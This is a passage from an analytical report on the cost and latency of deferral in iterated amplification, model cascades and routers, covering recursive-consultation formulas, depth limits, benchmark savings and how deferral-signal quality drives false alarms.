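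1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 200 steps per task and a deferral rate of 1% per step, about 87% of tasks wait at least once, and the average task waits twice. To reduce the 87% to 10%, the model could defer on only about one step in 1,900.

The financial overhead doesn't compound in this way. With *k* = 20, the 200-step task costs 200 fast calls, plus the equivalent of 40 more for the two consultations it needs on average. The overhead is 20%, the same as for a single question with a 1% deferral rate.

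Experiments with shorter tasks suggest how common interruptions could be. In one arrangement that Sarukkai and colleagues tested, the cheap model proposed three actions at each step, and the expensive model took over the step if the three differed. In ALFWorld, a set of simple planning tasks, the expensive model took over 3.9% of steps, and the average task had 9.9 steps. In AppWorld, where the model has to use apps such as email and calendars, it took over 22.2% of steps, and the average task had 12. If those deferrals were independent, about a third of ALFWorld tasks and 95% of AppWorld tasks would have involved the expensive model at least once. The true shares could be lower, because deferrals may cluster in the hardest tasks, leaving more of the other tasks with none.

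The cost formula assumes a fixed number of fast calls, but access to the expensive model can shorten tasks. In ALFWorld, it cut the average task from 12.1 steps to 9.9 and the total cost by about 4%, compared with the cheap model working alone with the same demonstrations. A well-timed consultation can therefore recover its cost by preventing wasted steps. In AppWorld, tasks stayed about the same length and the cost rose by 89%.

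Consulting the slow system can take a long time even when it saves money, particularly if that system includes a person. Suppose each fast step takes 2 seconds and the person usually replies within an hour. A competing system that never defers would finish a 200-step task in about seven minutes. A system that deferred 1% of steps could need around two hours more, mostly to wait for two replies.

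## What does one consultation cost, and what if it triggers more?

In the closest published experiments, a model that consulted copies of itself cost about 7 to 20 times as much as the same model answering directly. Consulting a person can cost far more. The cost ratio *k* can also rise with the deferral rate, because some of the slow system's sub-questions may also be hard enough to defer.

### Models that call themselves

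A close working relative of amplification is the recursive language model, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced in *Recursive Language Models* as a way to handle very long texts. The model doesn't read the whole text at once. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on as many pieces as it likes and combines the results. In the runs most like iterated amplification, one model, Qwen3-Coder, did everything. The model and the questions stayed the same, and only the method changed:

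| Task | Direct call | With sub-calls | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large code repositories | $0.13, score 20 | $0.92, score 56 | 7 |
| Sorting and counting the lines of a long list | $0.06, score 36 | $0.61, score 48 | 10 |
| Finding every pair of users who meet a condition | $0.05, score 0.1 | $1.02, score 23 | 20 |

The ratios are rough because costs are rounded to the nearest cent, and some repositories were too long for a direct call. The comparison also doesn't hold quality fixed. On the last task the direct call got almost nothing right, so the extra money paid for answers the model could not otherwise give.

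Cheaper sub-calls lower the ratio. When GPT-5 directed the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls, the ratios on the same three tasks were about 0.8, 3 and 2. An amplified system could save money in the same way if a smaller model can answer its simplest sub-questions. In the basic scheme, though, the fast model itself answers the sub-questions, so the Qwen figures are the better guide.

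A more expensive method can also give a worse answer. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that read the whole list, ran code and called the model as it worked. With Qwen3-Coder on the counting task, the agent cost about 30 times as much as a direct call and scored 32, while the direct call scored 36.

Zhang and colleagues found that the median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model struggled raised the average. In one set of GPT-5 runs, where sub-calls could make further sub-calls, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. In another run, Qwen3-Coder worked out the answer, repeated the work several times, and then returned a different, wrong answer. An operator who budgeted for the median run would set aside far too little, because the total bill depends on the average.

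Training may reduce these costs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive runs. The model then made better decisions and fewer mistakes, so it worked more than three times as fast and cost much less to run. Training a model to split questions well could therefore lower *k* without changing the deferral rate.

The wait can grow much faster than the bill. Daren Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, timed DeepSeek v3.2 on the easy job of finding one item in a long text:

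- A direct call took 3.6 seconds and was always right.
- One level of sub-calls took 89.3 seconds and was right 85% of the time.
- Two levels took 344.5 seconds and were right 70% of the time.

Each result comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the accuracy figures are imprecise. The second level nearly quadrupled the wait, but token use fell from about 25,200 to 20,100. Much of the delay in such systems comes from making calls one after another, and Zhang and colleagues expect running them in parallel to shorten it considerably.

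### Long reasoning and teams of agents

A hard question can also cost more because the model reasons for longer. Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, but they compared different models, so the gap reflects both longer answers and different prices per token. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) lists a million output tokens at $0.60 from GPT-4o mini and $7 from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so R1 would have cost about 12 times as much even if it produced no more tokens.

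When one model does both jobs, the price per token stays the same, so *k* depends mainly on length. If a direct answer takes 200 tokens and the model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning before giving the same answer, *k* is about 31, ignoring the question's tokens.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting work, gives a sense of scale for teams of agents by counting how many subagents each model started. Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Several other models averaged between 2.3 and 3.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely delegated. A subagent may do much more or much less than one direct call, so these counts are not cost ratios. The models that delegated most didn't gain the most from the software that let them delegate, and *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better performance.

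Splitting a task into fewer, larger pieces can cost more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) analyzes a system in which several model calls attempt each piece of a long task and vote on the result. If each piece is a single step, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps: going from a thousand steps to a million raises it about 2,000-fold. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because separate attempts at a long piece rarely agree exactly. This result applies to tasks that split neatly into known steps, for which a slow system that makes many small calls may be the cheapest reliable one, even though its *k* is very large.

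### When the consultation needs a person

A person's time can easily cost more than all the model calls in a consultation. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a cost formula for AI agents whose doubtful work goes to a human reviewer. It is the cascade formula with a human review in place of the slow system. They applied the method to 750 audits of hospital records, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. They measured how many cases would need review but left each operator to fill in the price of a review and the wait for one.

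Suppose an agent's audit costs $0.50 and a clinician who costs $120 an hour spends ten minutes on each review. A review then costs $20, so *k* is 40. To meet a target of 76% correct audits, Claude Sonnet 5 needed reviews on 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 39.2%, although their accuracy without review was almost identical. At these prices, the average audit would cost $6.42 with Sonnet 5 and $8.34 with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it for the clinician's time.

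Cheaper models make a human consultation relatively more expensive. If the cost of the agent's audit fell to $0.05 and the clinician's pay stayed the same, *k* would rise from 40 to 400. The average audit with Sonnet 5 would still cost $5.97, about 119 times what a rival would pay using the agent alone.

Waiting time depends on staffing. With 1,000 audits a day and a review rate of 29.6%, clinicians would spend about 49 hours a day reviewing, which is full-time work for six people. If they all worked office hours, a case that arrived in the evening would wait until morning, however quickly the agent finished its part.

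Reviewers also make mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would correctly decide 90% of the cases sent to them. When they lowered that to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76% across all the systems and accuracy targets they tried. A cheaper but less accurate reviewer could therefore increase the total cost.

Accepting or correcting a finished audit is also simpler than the person's job in an amplified system. That job could take much longer than ten minutes, and the model calls would add to the cost.

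### When sub-questions need consultations too

The fast model may have low confidence in its answers to some of the slow system's sub-questions. If it can defer those sub-questions too, one question can lead to a tree of consultations.

Suppose that every deferred question leads to *b* sub-questions, and that the fast model defers each question with the same probability *p*, whether it came from a user or from the slow system. If a fast call costs 1, the average cost of a question, *T*, is one fast call plus, with probability *p*, the cost of *b* more questions of the same kind:

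*T* = 1 + *pbT*

Solving for *T* gives:

*T* = 1 / (1 − *pb*)

The product *pb* is the average number of new questions that each question produces. If it is below 1, each level of the tree is smaller on average than the one above, and the total stays finite. Once it reaches 1, the average cost is infinite. With ten sub-questions per consultation, that happens at a deferral rate of 10%:

| Deferral rate (*p*) | Average cost without further deferral (1 + *pb*) | Average cost with further deferral (*T*) | Cost of one consultation (*k* = *bT*) |
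|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 9% | 1.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

The last column shows how this differs from an ordinary cascade. The cascade formula, 1 + *pk*, still gives the right total, but *k* now depends on *p*. Lowering the deferral rate from 9% to 5% nearly halves the number of consultations on users' questions and cuts the cost of each one to a fifth.

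Recursion adds little to the cost when an operator keeps the deferral rate low enough to meet a strict cost limit. To keep the overhead within 10% of a rival that never defers, the fast model could defer 1% of questions if sub-questions never needed further help, and 0.91% if they could be deferred too. At a deferral rate of 8% or 9%, however, a small change in the questions could raise costs sharply.

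This formula is a standard result about branching processes, which describe populations whose members each have a random number of offspring. Molly Wang's *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses the same formula for the expected size of a tree of AI agents. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) covers whether such a process ends. If the average number of offspring is at most 1, the population eventually dies out, but above 1 it may grow forever. With ten sub-questions and a deferral rate of 20%, about 17% of users' questions would start a tree that never finished.

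Even below the threshold, the average can be a poor guide to how many fast calls a single question will use. At a deferral rate of 9%, 91% of questions use exactly one fast call, while the other 9% use 101 on average. Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern of low medians and high outliers. At the 9% rate, the standard deviation is about 90 fast calls per question, so if a service answers 1,000 questions a day, even its daily average would typically be about 3 calls above or below the expected 10.

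With two sub-questions per consultation, the threshold is a deferral rate of 50%. A lemma in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) implies that, below that rate, the chance of a tree exceeding a given size shrinks exponentially as the size increases. The decline is slower near the threshold, so very large trees remain a budgeting problem there.

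The formula leaves out the work of splitting questions and combining answers. In a recursive method that *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) analyzes, each of the simplest questions takes one model call, and each question above them takes two, one to split it and one to calculate the result. If this work costs *c* per consultation, the average becomes:

*T* = (1 + *pc*) / (1 − *pb*)

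With ten sub-questions and a deferral rate of 5%, adding two calls to each consultation raises the average from 2 calls to 2.2. If each consultation instead takes an amount of a person's time equivalent to 40 fast calls, the average is 6. The threshold stays at 10% because *c* doesn't affect how many new questions appear, but a person may have to work at every branching point in the tree.

### Are the sub-questions easier?

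The calculation assumes that sub-questions are as likely to need help as the original. They may well be easier, since a question at the edge of the fast model's ability should split into questions it has already been trained on.

If the deferral rate starts at 9% and halves at each level, the average cost with ten sub-questions is 2.4, compared with 10 if the rate stays constant. Starting from 20%, it is 6.3 instead of infinite. The average cost can therefore stay low even if the deferral rate at the top level is well above the threshold, provided the questions get easier quickly enough.

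*Quine* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which delegation grew and then stopped. An agent had to search 1,000 files but could take only eight turns, so it started ten workers. Some of these started more workers, adding another 25. That is an average of 2.5 for each of the ten, far above the threshold, but the 25 started none. The whole search took 36 sessions. This was one exploratory run on a task that splits easily, so it doesn't show how often delegation would stop this soon on harder problems.

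Shared difficulty, however, raises the average cost. A question about an unfamiliar area of law may split into ten questions about the same area, and the fast model may be unsure of them all. Suppose it defers 1% of questions on familiar subjects and 9% on unfamiliar ones, users ask equal numbers of each, and sub-questions stay on the same subject. The deferral rate on users' questions is 5%, which would give an average cost of 2 if it applied to every question. The true average is about 5.6, because the unfamiliar questions cost 10 each.

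An operator who measures only the overall deferral rate could miss this. Measuring how often the fast model defers *sub-questions*, separately for each subject and level, would give a much better estimate.

### Are the sub-questions cheaper?

The calculation also assumes that a sub-question costs as much as the question it came from. It will often cost less, because the model has less to read. If each sub-question costs *s* times as much as the question above it, *pbs* replaces *pb* in the formula. Cutting a document into ten equal parts makes *s* one-tenth, so at a deferral rate of 20% the average cost is 1.25. If each of the ten sub-questions requires half the original document, *s* is one-half and the average cost becomes infinite at the same deferral rate.

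Real systems often repeat material. *Spine* (2026) notes that, for coding agents, finer splitting requires more agent runs and more messages between agents. Some of those messages contribute little, but the receiving agents must still process them. Ordinary caching lets a model reuse earlier work on the same text, but it fails when the shared text follows different opening instructions, so each agent processes it again. Developers can reduce this waste by giving each sub-question only the material it needs, though one that lacks important context may be harder to answer and more likely to need deferral.

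### Limits on the tree

The simplest protection is a limit on the number of levels. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), which trains agents to delegate to copies of themselves, limits both the depth of delegation and the number of steps each agent can take. A limit keeps the cost finite but leaves some questions unresolved. With ten sub-questions per consultation and at most three levels of splitting, the formula's assumptions give:

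| Deferral rate (*p*) | Average cost | Users' questions with at least one unresolved part |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9% | 3.44 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 20% | 15 | 17% |

Here an unresolved part is one that the fast model would have deferred if the limit had allowed it. At a deferral rate of 5%, the limit interferes with about 9% of the users' questions that reach the slow system. At 20%, it interferes with about 85% of them, and the average compute is still that of 15 fast calls. A depth limit works well against an occasional huge tree, but it can't make up for deferring too often.

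Shallow trees also have a theoretical limitation. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the number of levels is fixed, recursion can solve only the kinds of problems that simpler methods, such as summarizing earlier work, can also solve. Deeper recursion can solve much harder problems, including some that take exponential time. The theorem doesn't account for expense, though, and few operators would pay for an exponential number of calls.

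A different safeguard requires each agent to keep some of the work. *LCM* (2026) describes how an agent might hand its entire task to a copy, which hands it to another, so that none of them does the work. To prevent this, a subagent must state which part it will pass on and which part it will do itself before delegating. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its tests, even without a depth limit. The rule is better at preventing endless chains than at limiting total compute, since an agent could keep a small piece and still split the rest ten ways.

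An operator can also limit the total spent on each question, as Evans and colleagues do when they cap the slow process's calls. They describe amplification as an "anytime" method, one whose answers become more accurate with more computation, so a system that reaches the limit could return its best answer so far. It would still have to decide which sub-questions to split first and how far to split them, and a poor choice could use up the budget on parts that hardly affect the answer.

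Tests at several budgets can show how low a spending limit can go before quality drops. In *APEX-Accounting*, raising the limit from $1 to $5 improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 11.2 points, while raising it again to $10 made no measurable difference. For that model and that work, a $5 limit would have capped the most expensive runs with almost no loss in quality, but the savings from a $1 limit would not have been worth the lower score.

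## How much have cascades and routers saved, and at what deferral rates?

In recent tests, cascades and routers that came close to the expensive model's accuracy cost between 8% and 81% less than using that model for everything. The same systems cost from a few percent to over 2,000% more than the cheap model alone. Most of those that chose between two models deferred between 7% and roughly 75% of inputs.

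### Early results

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported the best-known figure, savings of up to 98% at the accuracy of the best single model, such as GPT-4. Its cascades were built from 12 commercial models, with a small scoring model to judge whether each answer was reliable enough to accept. In the main example, a cascade classified financial headlines by which way the gold price was moving. It tried two cheap models, GPT-J and J1-Large, before GPT-4, and was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 on a fifth of GPT-4's budget.

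Conditions favored large savings because the tasks were narrow, the scoring model had trained on examples from the same datasets, and processing a prompt with GPT-4 in March 2023 cost 150 times as much as with GPT-J. If prompt processing makes up most of the bill, a system that saves 98% relative to GPT-4 still costs about three times as much as GPT-J alone.

Two routers followed in 2024, and Elbakoury and colleagues summarize their results. Hybrid LLM predicted whether a small model's answer would be as good as a large one's. When it deferred 60% of questions, quality didn't fall for two similar Llama models but fell by 10.3% for a pair with a wider gap in ability. RouteLLM, trained on people's preferences between answers, chose between Mixtral and GPT-4. It cut costs by 73% on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score, but on school mathematics it saved only 33% and kept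 about 87%. If all questions cost about the same to answer, those savings mean GPT-4 handled at most 27% of the conversation questions and 67% of the mathematics questions.

These systems used different models, tests and definitions of acceptable quality, so their savings were hard to compare. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) published more than 405,000 recorded model outcomes so that researchers could test routers on the same data. Later tests on newer models were less favorable to the early systems.

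### Retests on newer models

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested all three systems with Qwen3-235B as the cheap model and GPT-5 as the expensive one. The ten tests covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, instruction following and tool use.

| System | Average accuracy | Total cost | Saving over GPT-5 | Overhead over Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 | 94% | None |
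| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $18.65 | 85% | 169% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 | 53% | 754% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 | 11% | 1,505% |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $125.60 | None | 1,712% |

Only RouteLLM kept GPT-5's accuracy, and it saved little. Nearly all of that saving came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the cheap model was more accurate than GPT-5. On most of the other tests, RouteLLM cost about as much as GPT-5 alone, which suggests it deferred almost every question to GPT-5.

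FrugalGPT did no better than sending a random 44% of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B, which would have cost the same and scored about 60.2%. These systems might have done better with other settings, but random mixing is a useful minimum standard because it needs no deferral signal. Elbakoury and colleagues applied the same standard to a router they had trained. On 2,500 new mathematics questions, the router scored 96.28%, and random mixing at the same cost scored 96.32%.

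The best result in the benchmark came from Avengers-Pro, which groups similar questions and picks a model for each group based on accuracy and cost. Choosing among 13 models, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, though it still cost around 1,140% more than Qwen3-235B. Some of the same people worked on both Avengers-Pro and the benchmark, so this result isn't independent. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

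Li and colleagues also calculated that a router with perfect hindsight, which picks the cheapest model that got each question right, would score 85.7% for $23.04. That is far more accurate than GPT-5 and costs 82% less, but it is still more than three times the cost of Qwen3-235B. Better routing could therefore save a lot of money without bringing the cost close to the cheap model's, at least on questions this hard.

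A newer toolkit, *LLMRouter* (2026), covers more than 16 routers and adds tasks that involve images, time series, memory and individual users' preferences.

### Scoring students' explanations

The clearest recent measurements of cascades come from *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), which tested them on 2,100 scoring decisions from Khan Academy, an online learning provider. High-school students had explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot, and the models judged whether each explanation met a given criterion. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority of three experts.

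The cheap model gave a judgment and a confidence score in a single call. If the confidence was below a threshold, the expensive model's judgment replaced the cheap model's. For each pair of models, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, within 0.02 of the expensive model's. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

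| Cheap and expensive model | Deferral rate | Cost ratio (*k*) | Saving | Overhead | Agreement: cheap, cascade, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 5.8 | 76% | 38% | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 14 | 81% | 180% | 0.74, 0.78, 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 23 | 49% | 1,080% | 0.68, 0.76, 0.77 |

The Gemini cascade saved the most, but its overhead was nearly five times that of the Claude cascade. It was also the only one to miss the accuracy target, because Flash-Lite gave nearly the same confidence score every time. The GPT cascade met the target but deferred almost half of all decisions, partly because GPT-5.4 nano underestimated its accuracy.

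The GPT cascade's users would have gained more from a better cheap model than from deferral. The cascade cost about $3.54 per 1,000 decisions, while Claude Haiku alone cost $1.64 and agreed with the experts slightly more often than either the cascade or GPT-5.4. The difference in agreement is within the margin of error, but a developer comparing only models from the same company would have missed the cheaper option.

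Deferral also left many hard cases unresolved. On the decisions that Haiku deferred, its own agreement with the experts was only 0.21. Opus raised agreement on those decisions to 0.47, but this was well below its overall 0.82, so Opus's overall agreement was a poor guide to its performance on deferred cases.

The delays, in seconds, show why a median can mislead:

| Models | Median: cheap, cascade, expensive | 95th percentile: cheap, cascade, expensive |
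|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.0, 2.1, 5.3 | 2.9, 8.2, 14.8 |
| Gemini | 1.5, 1.6, 9.1 | 2.1, 14.4, 36.2 |
| GPT | 0.7, 1.2, 3.4 | 1.2, 10.5, 11.2 |

The GPT cascade deferred 47% of decisions, but its median delay was still 64% below GPT-5.4's because the faster model handled just over half of the decisions alone. If the deferral rate had passed 50%, the median decision would have waited for both models, and the median delay would have risen sharply.

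The 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of decisions exceed, fell by just 6% and was more than eight times as long as with GPT-5.4 nano alone. A student who needs a score before the next question would notice those waits, regardless of the median delay.

### Predicting failure before the model answers

A router can save the cost of a failed first attempt if it can predict that the cheap model will fail. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to make this prediction from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a question. The model doesn't have to write an answer first.

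On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they used this prediction to choose between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B with a medium amount of reasoning. The system matched the larger model's accuracy of about 91% and cost 17% less. The larger model cost 3.6 times as much as the smaller one, so the system cost nearly 200% more than the smaller one. Those costs imply that the system deferred roughly three-quarters of the questions, assuming the deferred ones cost about as much as average.

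The savings looked much larger when the router had five options: two 7B models and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of high-effort GPT-OSS-20B at about 70% lower cost.

Much of that saving, however, was available without a router. GPT-OSS-20B scored 91.4% for $11.78 at medium effort and 92.0% for $40 at high effort, so using medium effort for every question would have saved 71% and lost 0.6 percentage points. In the closest matching run, the router used high effort for only 1% of questions and scored 92.1% for $12.56. That was 0.7 percentage points higher than medium effort alone, for about 7% more money.

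The router had less room to save on AIME 2025, a set of 30 much harder problems. To match high effort's 28 correct answers, it used high effort for 53% of the questions and medium effort for 43%, saving about a third of the cost. The router cost $1.13 for the whole test, compared with about $0.04 for the cheapest model, but this overhead of more than 2,000% means little because the cheapest model solved only three problems.

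### Deferring when the cheap model gives no answer

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026) tested several routers and cascades on LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about biology research. The smallest overhead for a worthwhile gain in accuracy came from having Claude Haiku 5.5 answer first and passing the question to GPT-5.6 Luna whenever Haiku abstained or refused.

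| System | Correct out of 144 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 85 (59.0%) | $0.637 |
| Luna alone | 86 (59.7%) | $0.826 |
| Cascade | 92 (63.9%) | $0.710 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone | 99 (68.8%) | $7.858 |

The cascade deferred 16 questions, or 11%, and Luna got seven of them right. The cascade cost 11% more than Haiku and 14% less than Luna, and it scored higher than both. Without three questions that closely resembled earlier ones, and with equal weight for each type of task, the cascade scored 63.47% and Haiku 58.56%.

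The advantage over Luna may not be reliable. In an earlier round of 120 questions, the same rule scored 80, compared with 71 for Haiku and 82 for Luna. The rule beat Haiku in both rounds.

This rule works well because it never defers a question that Haiku has already answered correctly. But it misses wrong answers, and the cascade accepted 43 of them from Haiku.

More sophisticated rules gained little. One, trained on the text of Haiku's answers and held to a spending limit, deferred only four questions. It gained two correct answers for about 2% more money, but two answers are too few to show that it beat random mixing. Tariq and Guinan also tried routing between two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, on 40 development-set questions. Each model got 30 right, and so did the best routers. One router sent four questions to Astra and raised the bill by 48%. Another sent only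 three, but they were unusually expensive and more than doubled the bill.

### Why the savings differ

Much of the variation comes from the price gap. If checking is free and deferred inputs are no longer than the rest, a cascade's saving is:

Saving = 1 − *p* − 1/*k*

The Claude scoring cascade deferred 6.6% of decisions before rounding. Opus cost 5.8 times as much as the cheap model, so the cheap model's calls cost 17% as much as using Opus for everything. Adding the cost of the deferred decisions leaves a saving of 76%. In the LAB-Bench test, Luna cost only 1.3 times as much as Haiku, so even a cascade that never deferred could have saved only 23%.

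A wide price gap raises the potential saving, but it also raises the overhead, which is *pk*. The GPT scoring pair had the highest cost ratio of the three, so it had the most to save, but each percentage point of deferral added 23% to the cost of the cheap model. This is why the LAB-Bench cascade could have both a small saving and a small overhead.

Savings depend on the mix of tasks, which determines how often the cheap model is good enough. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 94.5% for $0.43, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.14. A router can save nearly 80% on such a test by avoiding a more expensive model that is no more accurate. On AIME, the same method had to use the stronger settings for almost every question.

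Savings also shrink quickly as the accuracy target rises. Avengers-Pro has a setting that trades accuracy against cost, and Li and colleagues measured it at many points:

| Average accuracy | Total cost | Saving over GPT-5 | Overhead over Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.4% | $14.44 | 89% | 108% |
| 62.2% | $45.05 | 64% | 550% |
| 66.2% | $87.34 | 30% | 1,160% |
| 68.5% | $116.01 | 8% | 1,574% |

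Raising accuracy from 60.4% to 62.2% tripled the cost, mostly because the router began sending many questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of extremely difficult academic questions, to stronger models. Accuracy on that test rose from about 10% to 22%, while its cost rose from around $2.50 to $29. One group of hard questions can therefore make up most of the cost of a service that handles most other questions cheaply.

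The deferral check can cost more than it saves. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a router that, instead of reading activations, had every model answer each question five times and compared how consistent the answers were. On MATH this cost $77.88, almost twice as much as using the most expensive option for every question. They included it as a reference point rather than a practical design, but less extreme checks can also be expensive. In the imaginary three-model service that Elbakoury and colleagues analyze, automatic checks cost $66 a month. Using the middle model to judge the answers instead would cost $13,200 a month and cut the saving from 90% to 46%.

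The overhead can be large even when the test is easy and the cheap model is capable. The same researchers ran a cascade of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on GSM8K. It cost 54% less than Sol alone but, judging by the reported accuracy figures, deferred about 26% of questions. If the deferred questions cost about as much as the others, its overhead over Luna was around 300%.

### What carries over to an amplified system

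The same cost arithmetic applies to iterated amplification and distillation, and it makes the measured deferral rates look high. In the experiments closest to amplification, answering slowly through calls to copies of the same model cost roughly 7 to 20 times as much as answering directly. At those cost ratios, the Claude cascade's deferral rate of about 7% would mean an overhead of 46% to 132%. The LAB-Bench cascade came close to a 10% overhead, but only because its two models had similar prices, with a cost ratio of 1.3. A slow system that makes many calls to the fast model can't have a ratio that low.

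The long waits for deferred inputs carry over too, and would be even longer in an amplified system that makes its calls one after another or waits for a person.

It is less clear that the accuracy gains would carry over. A cascade benefits when the expensive model has learned something the cheap one hasn't, or makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that on about 6% of all the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and the cheap GPT-J was right. In the LAB-Bench test, Luna helped partly by answering questions Haiku had declined. A slow system made from many calls to Haiku might refuse those questions too, and splitting a question into parts doesn't supply a fact the model never learned.

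Splitting could help much more on problems that need long reasoning. Running GPT-OSS-20B at different effort levels resembles amplification more closely than using two separate models does, because it uses the same network throughout. On AIME, going from low to high effort raised its score from 40% to 93% and its cost about 25-fold. On MATH, its score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and its cost tenfold. The gain from extra computation therefore depends heavily on the task. Amplification organizes that computation differently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

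The method of choosing a threshold is harder to transfer. Burleigh could find the right confidence level for each cascade because experts had labeled every decision. Iterated amplification is meant to handle questions that have no such labels. Developers could label a sample of questions with the slow system's answers, but this would show only how often the fast model agrees with the slow system, not how often both are wrong.

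All these systems also target average accuracy, which can hide the failures that matter most for alignment. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but wrong on every question about a certain kind of medication interaction. A service that never deferred would meet a 99% accuracy target and still fail every patient who asked such a question. A test the size of Burleigh's would probably contain no examples of a failure that happens once in 10,000 decisions.

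The right confidence threshold depends on the stakes, so an aligned system might need to defer different inputs, and a different number of them, than a system tuned for average accuracy. The latter's deferral rates could be too high for film recommendations and far too low for requests to delete a company's backups.

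## How low can the deferral rate go before errors slip through?

The deferral rate depends on how many bad answers the operator is willing to miss and on how well the deferral signal separates bad answers from good ones. When serious errors are rare, even a good signal mostly flags answers that were fine, so most of the cost of deferral comes from false alarms.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the fast model makes a serious error on a share *e* of inputs, and the signal flags a share *d* of those errors along with a share *f* of the good answers. The deferral rate is then:

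*p* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table compares two settings of the signal when the fast model makes a serious error on 1% of inputs and a slow consultation costs as much as 15 fast calls.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 90% | 99% |
| Good answers flagged by mistake | 5% | 30% |
| Deferral rate | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| False alarms as a share of deferrals | 85% | 97% |
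| Serious errors missed per 10,000 inputs | 10 | 1 |
| Added cost per input | 88% of a fast call | 460% of a fast call |

Out of 10,000 inputs, the looser setting defers 585 and catches 90 errors, or one error for every 6.5 consultations. The stricter setting catches nine more errors but needs 2,484 more consultations. That is an average of 276 consultations for each additional error caught, which cost as much as 4,140 fast calls.

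Making the fast model more reliable doesn't remove the false alarms. Even if it never made a serious error, the looser setting would still defer 5% of inputs. A perfect signal would remove the false alarms, but the system would still have to defer the 1% of inputs with errors. At this cost ratio, those deferrals add 15% to the bill, which is too much for a developer who wants to keep costs within 10% of a rival that never defers.

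Real systems face similar trade-offs. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI judges that look for errors in other models' answers. In one test, the judges looked for claims that conflicted with the source material or went beyond it. A cheap judge from Perplexity missed 31.5% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. The two judges had almost identical balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on good and bad answers.

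However, the judges would lead to very different costs if used as deferral signals. If 1% of answers were bad, the Perplexity judge would defer 3.9% of inputs and GPT-6 Sol would defer 29%. About 35% of the answers in the test were bad, so the judges' error rates might differ on a service where bad answers are rare.

### How good are real signals?

Researchers often measure a signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

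The example above assumes an excellent signal. If the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, both settings correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, and again with serious errors on 1% of inputs, weaker signals require far more deferral:

| AUROC | Deferral rate to catch 90% of errors | Deferral rate to catch 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6% | 29% |
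| 0.90 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 87% |
| 0.63 | 79% | 97% |

The last two rows matter most, because *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) measured AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for signals based on a model's confidence. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and a signal designed to detect one kind of serious error could do much better than one designed to detect any wrong answer. But with signals like Bouchard's, a developer who wants to catch nearly all errors may have to defer most inputs.

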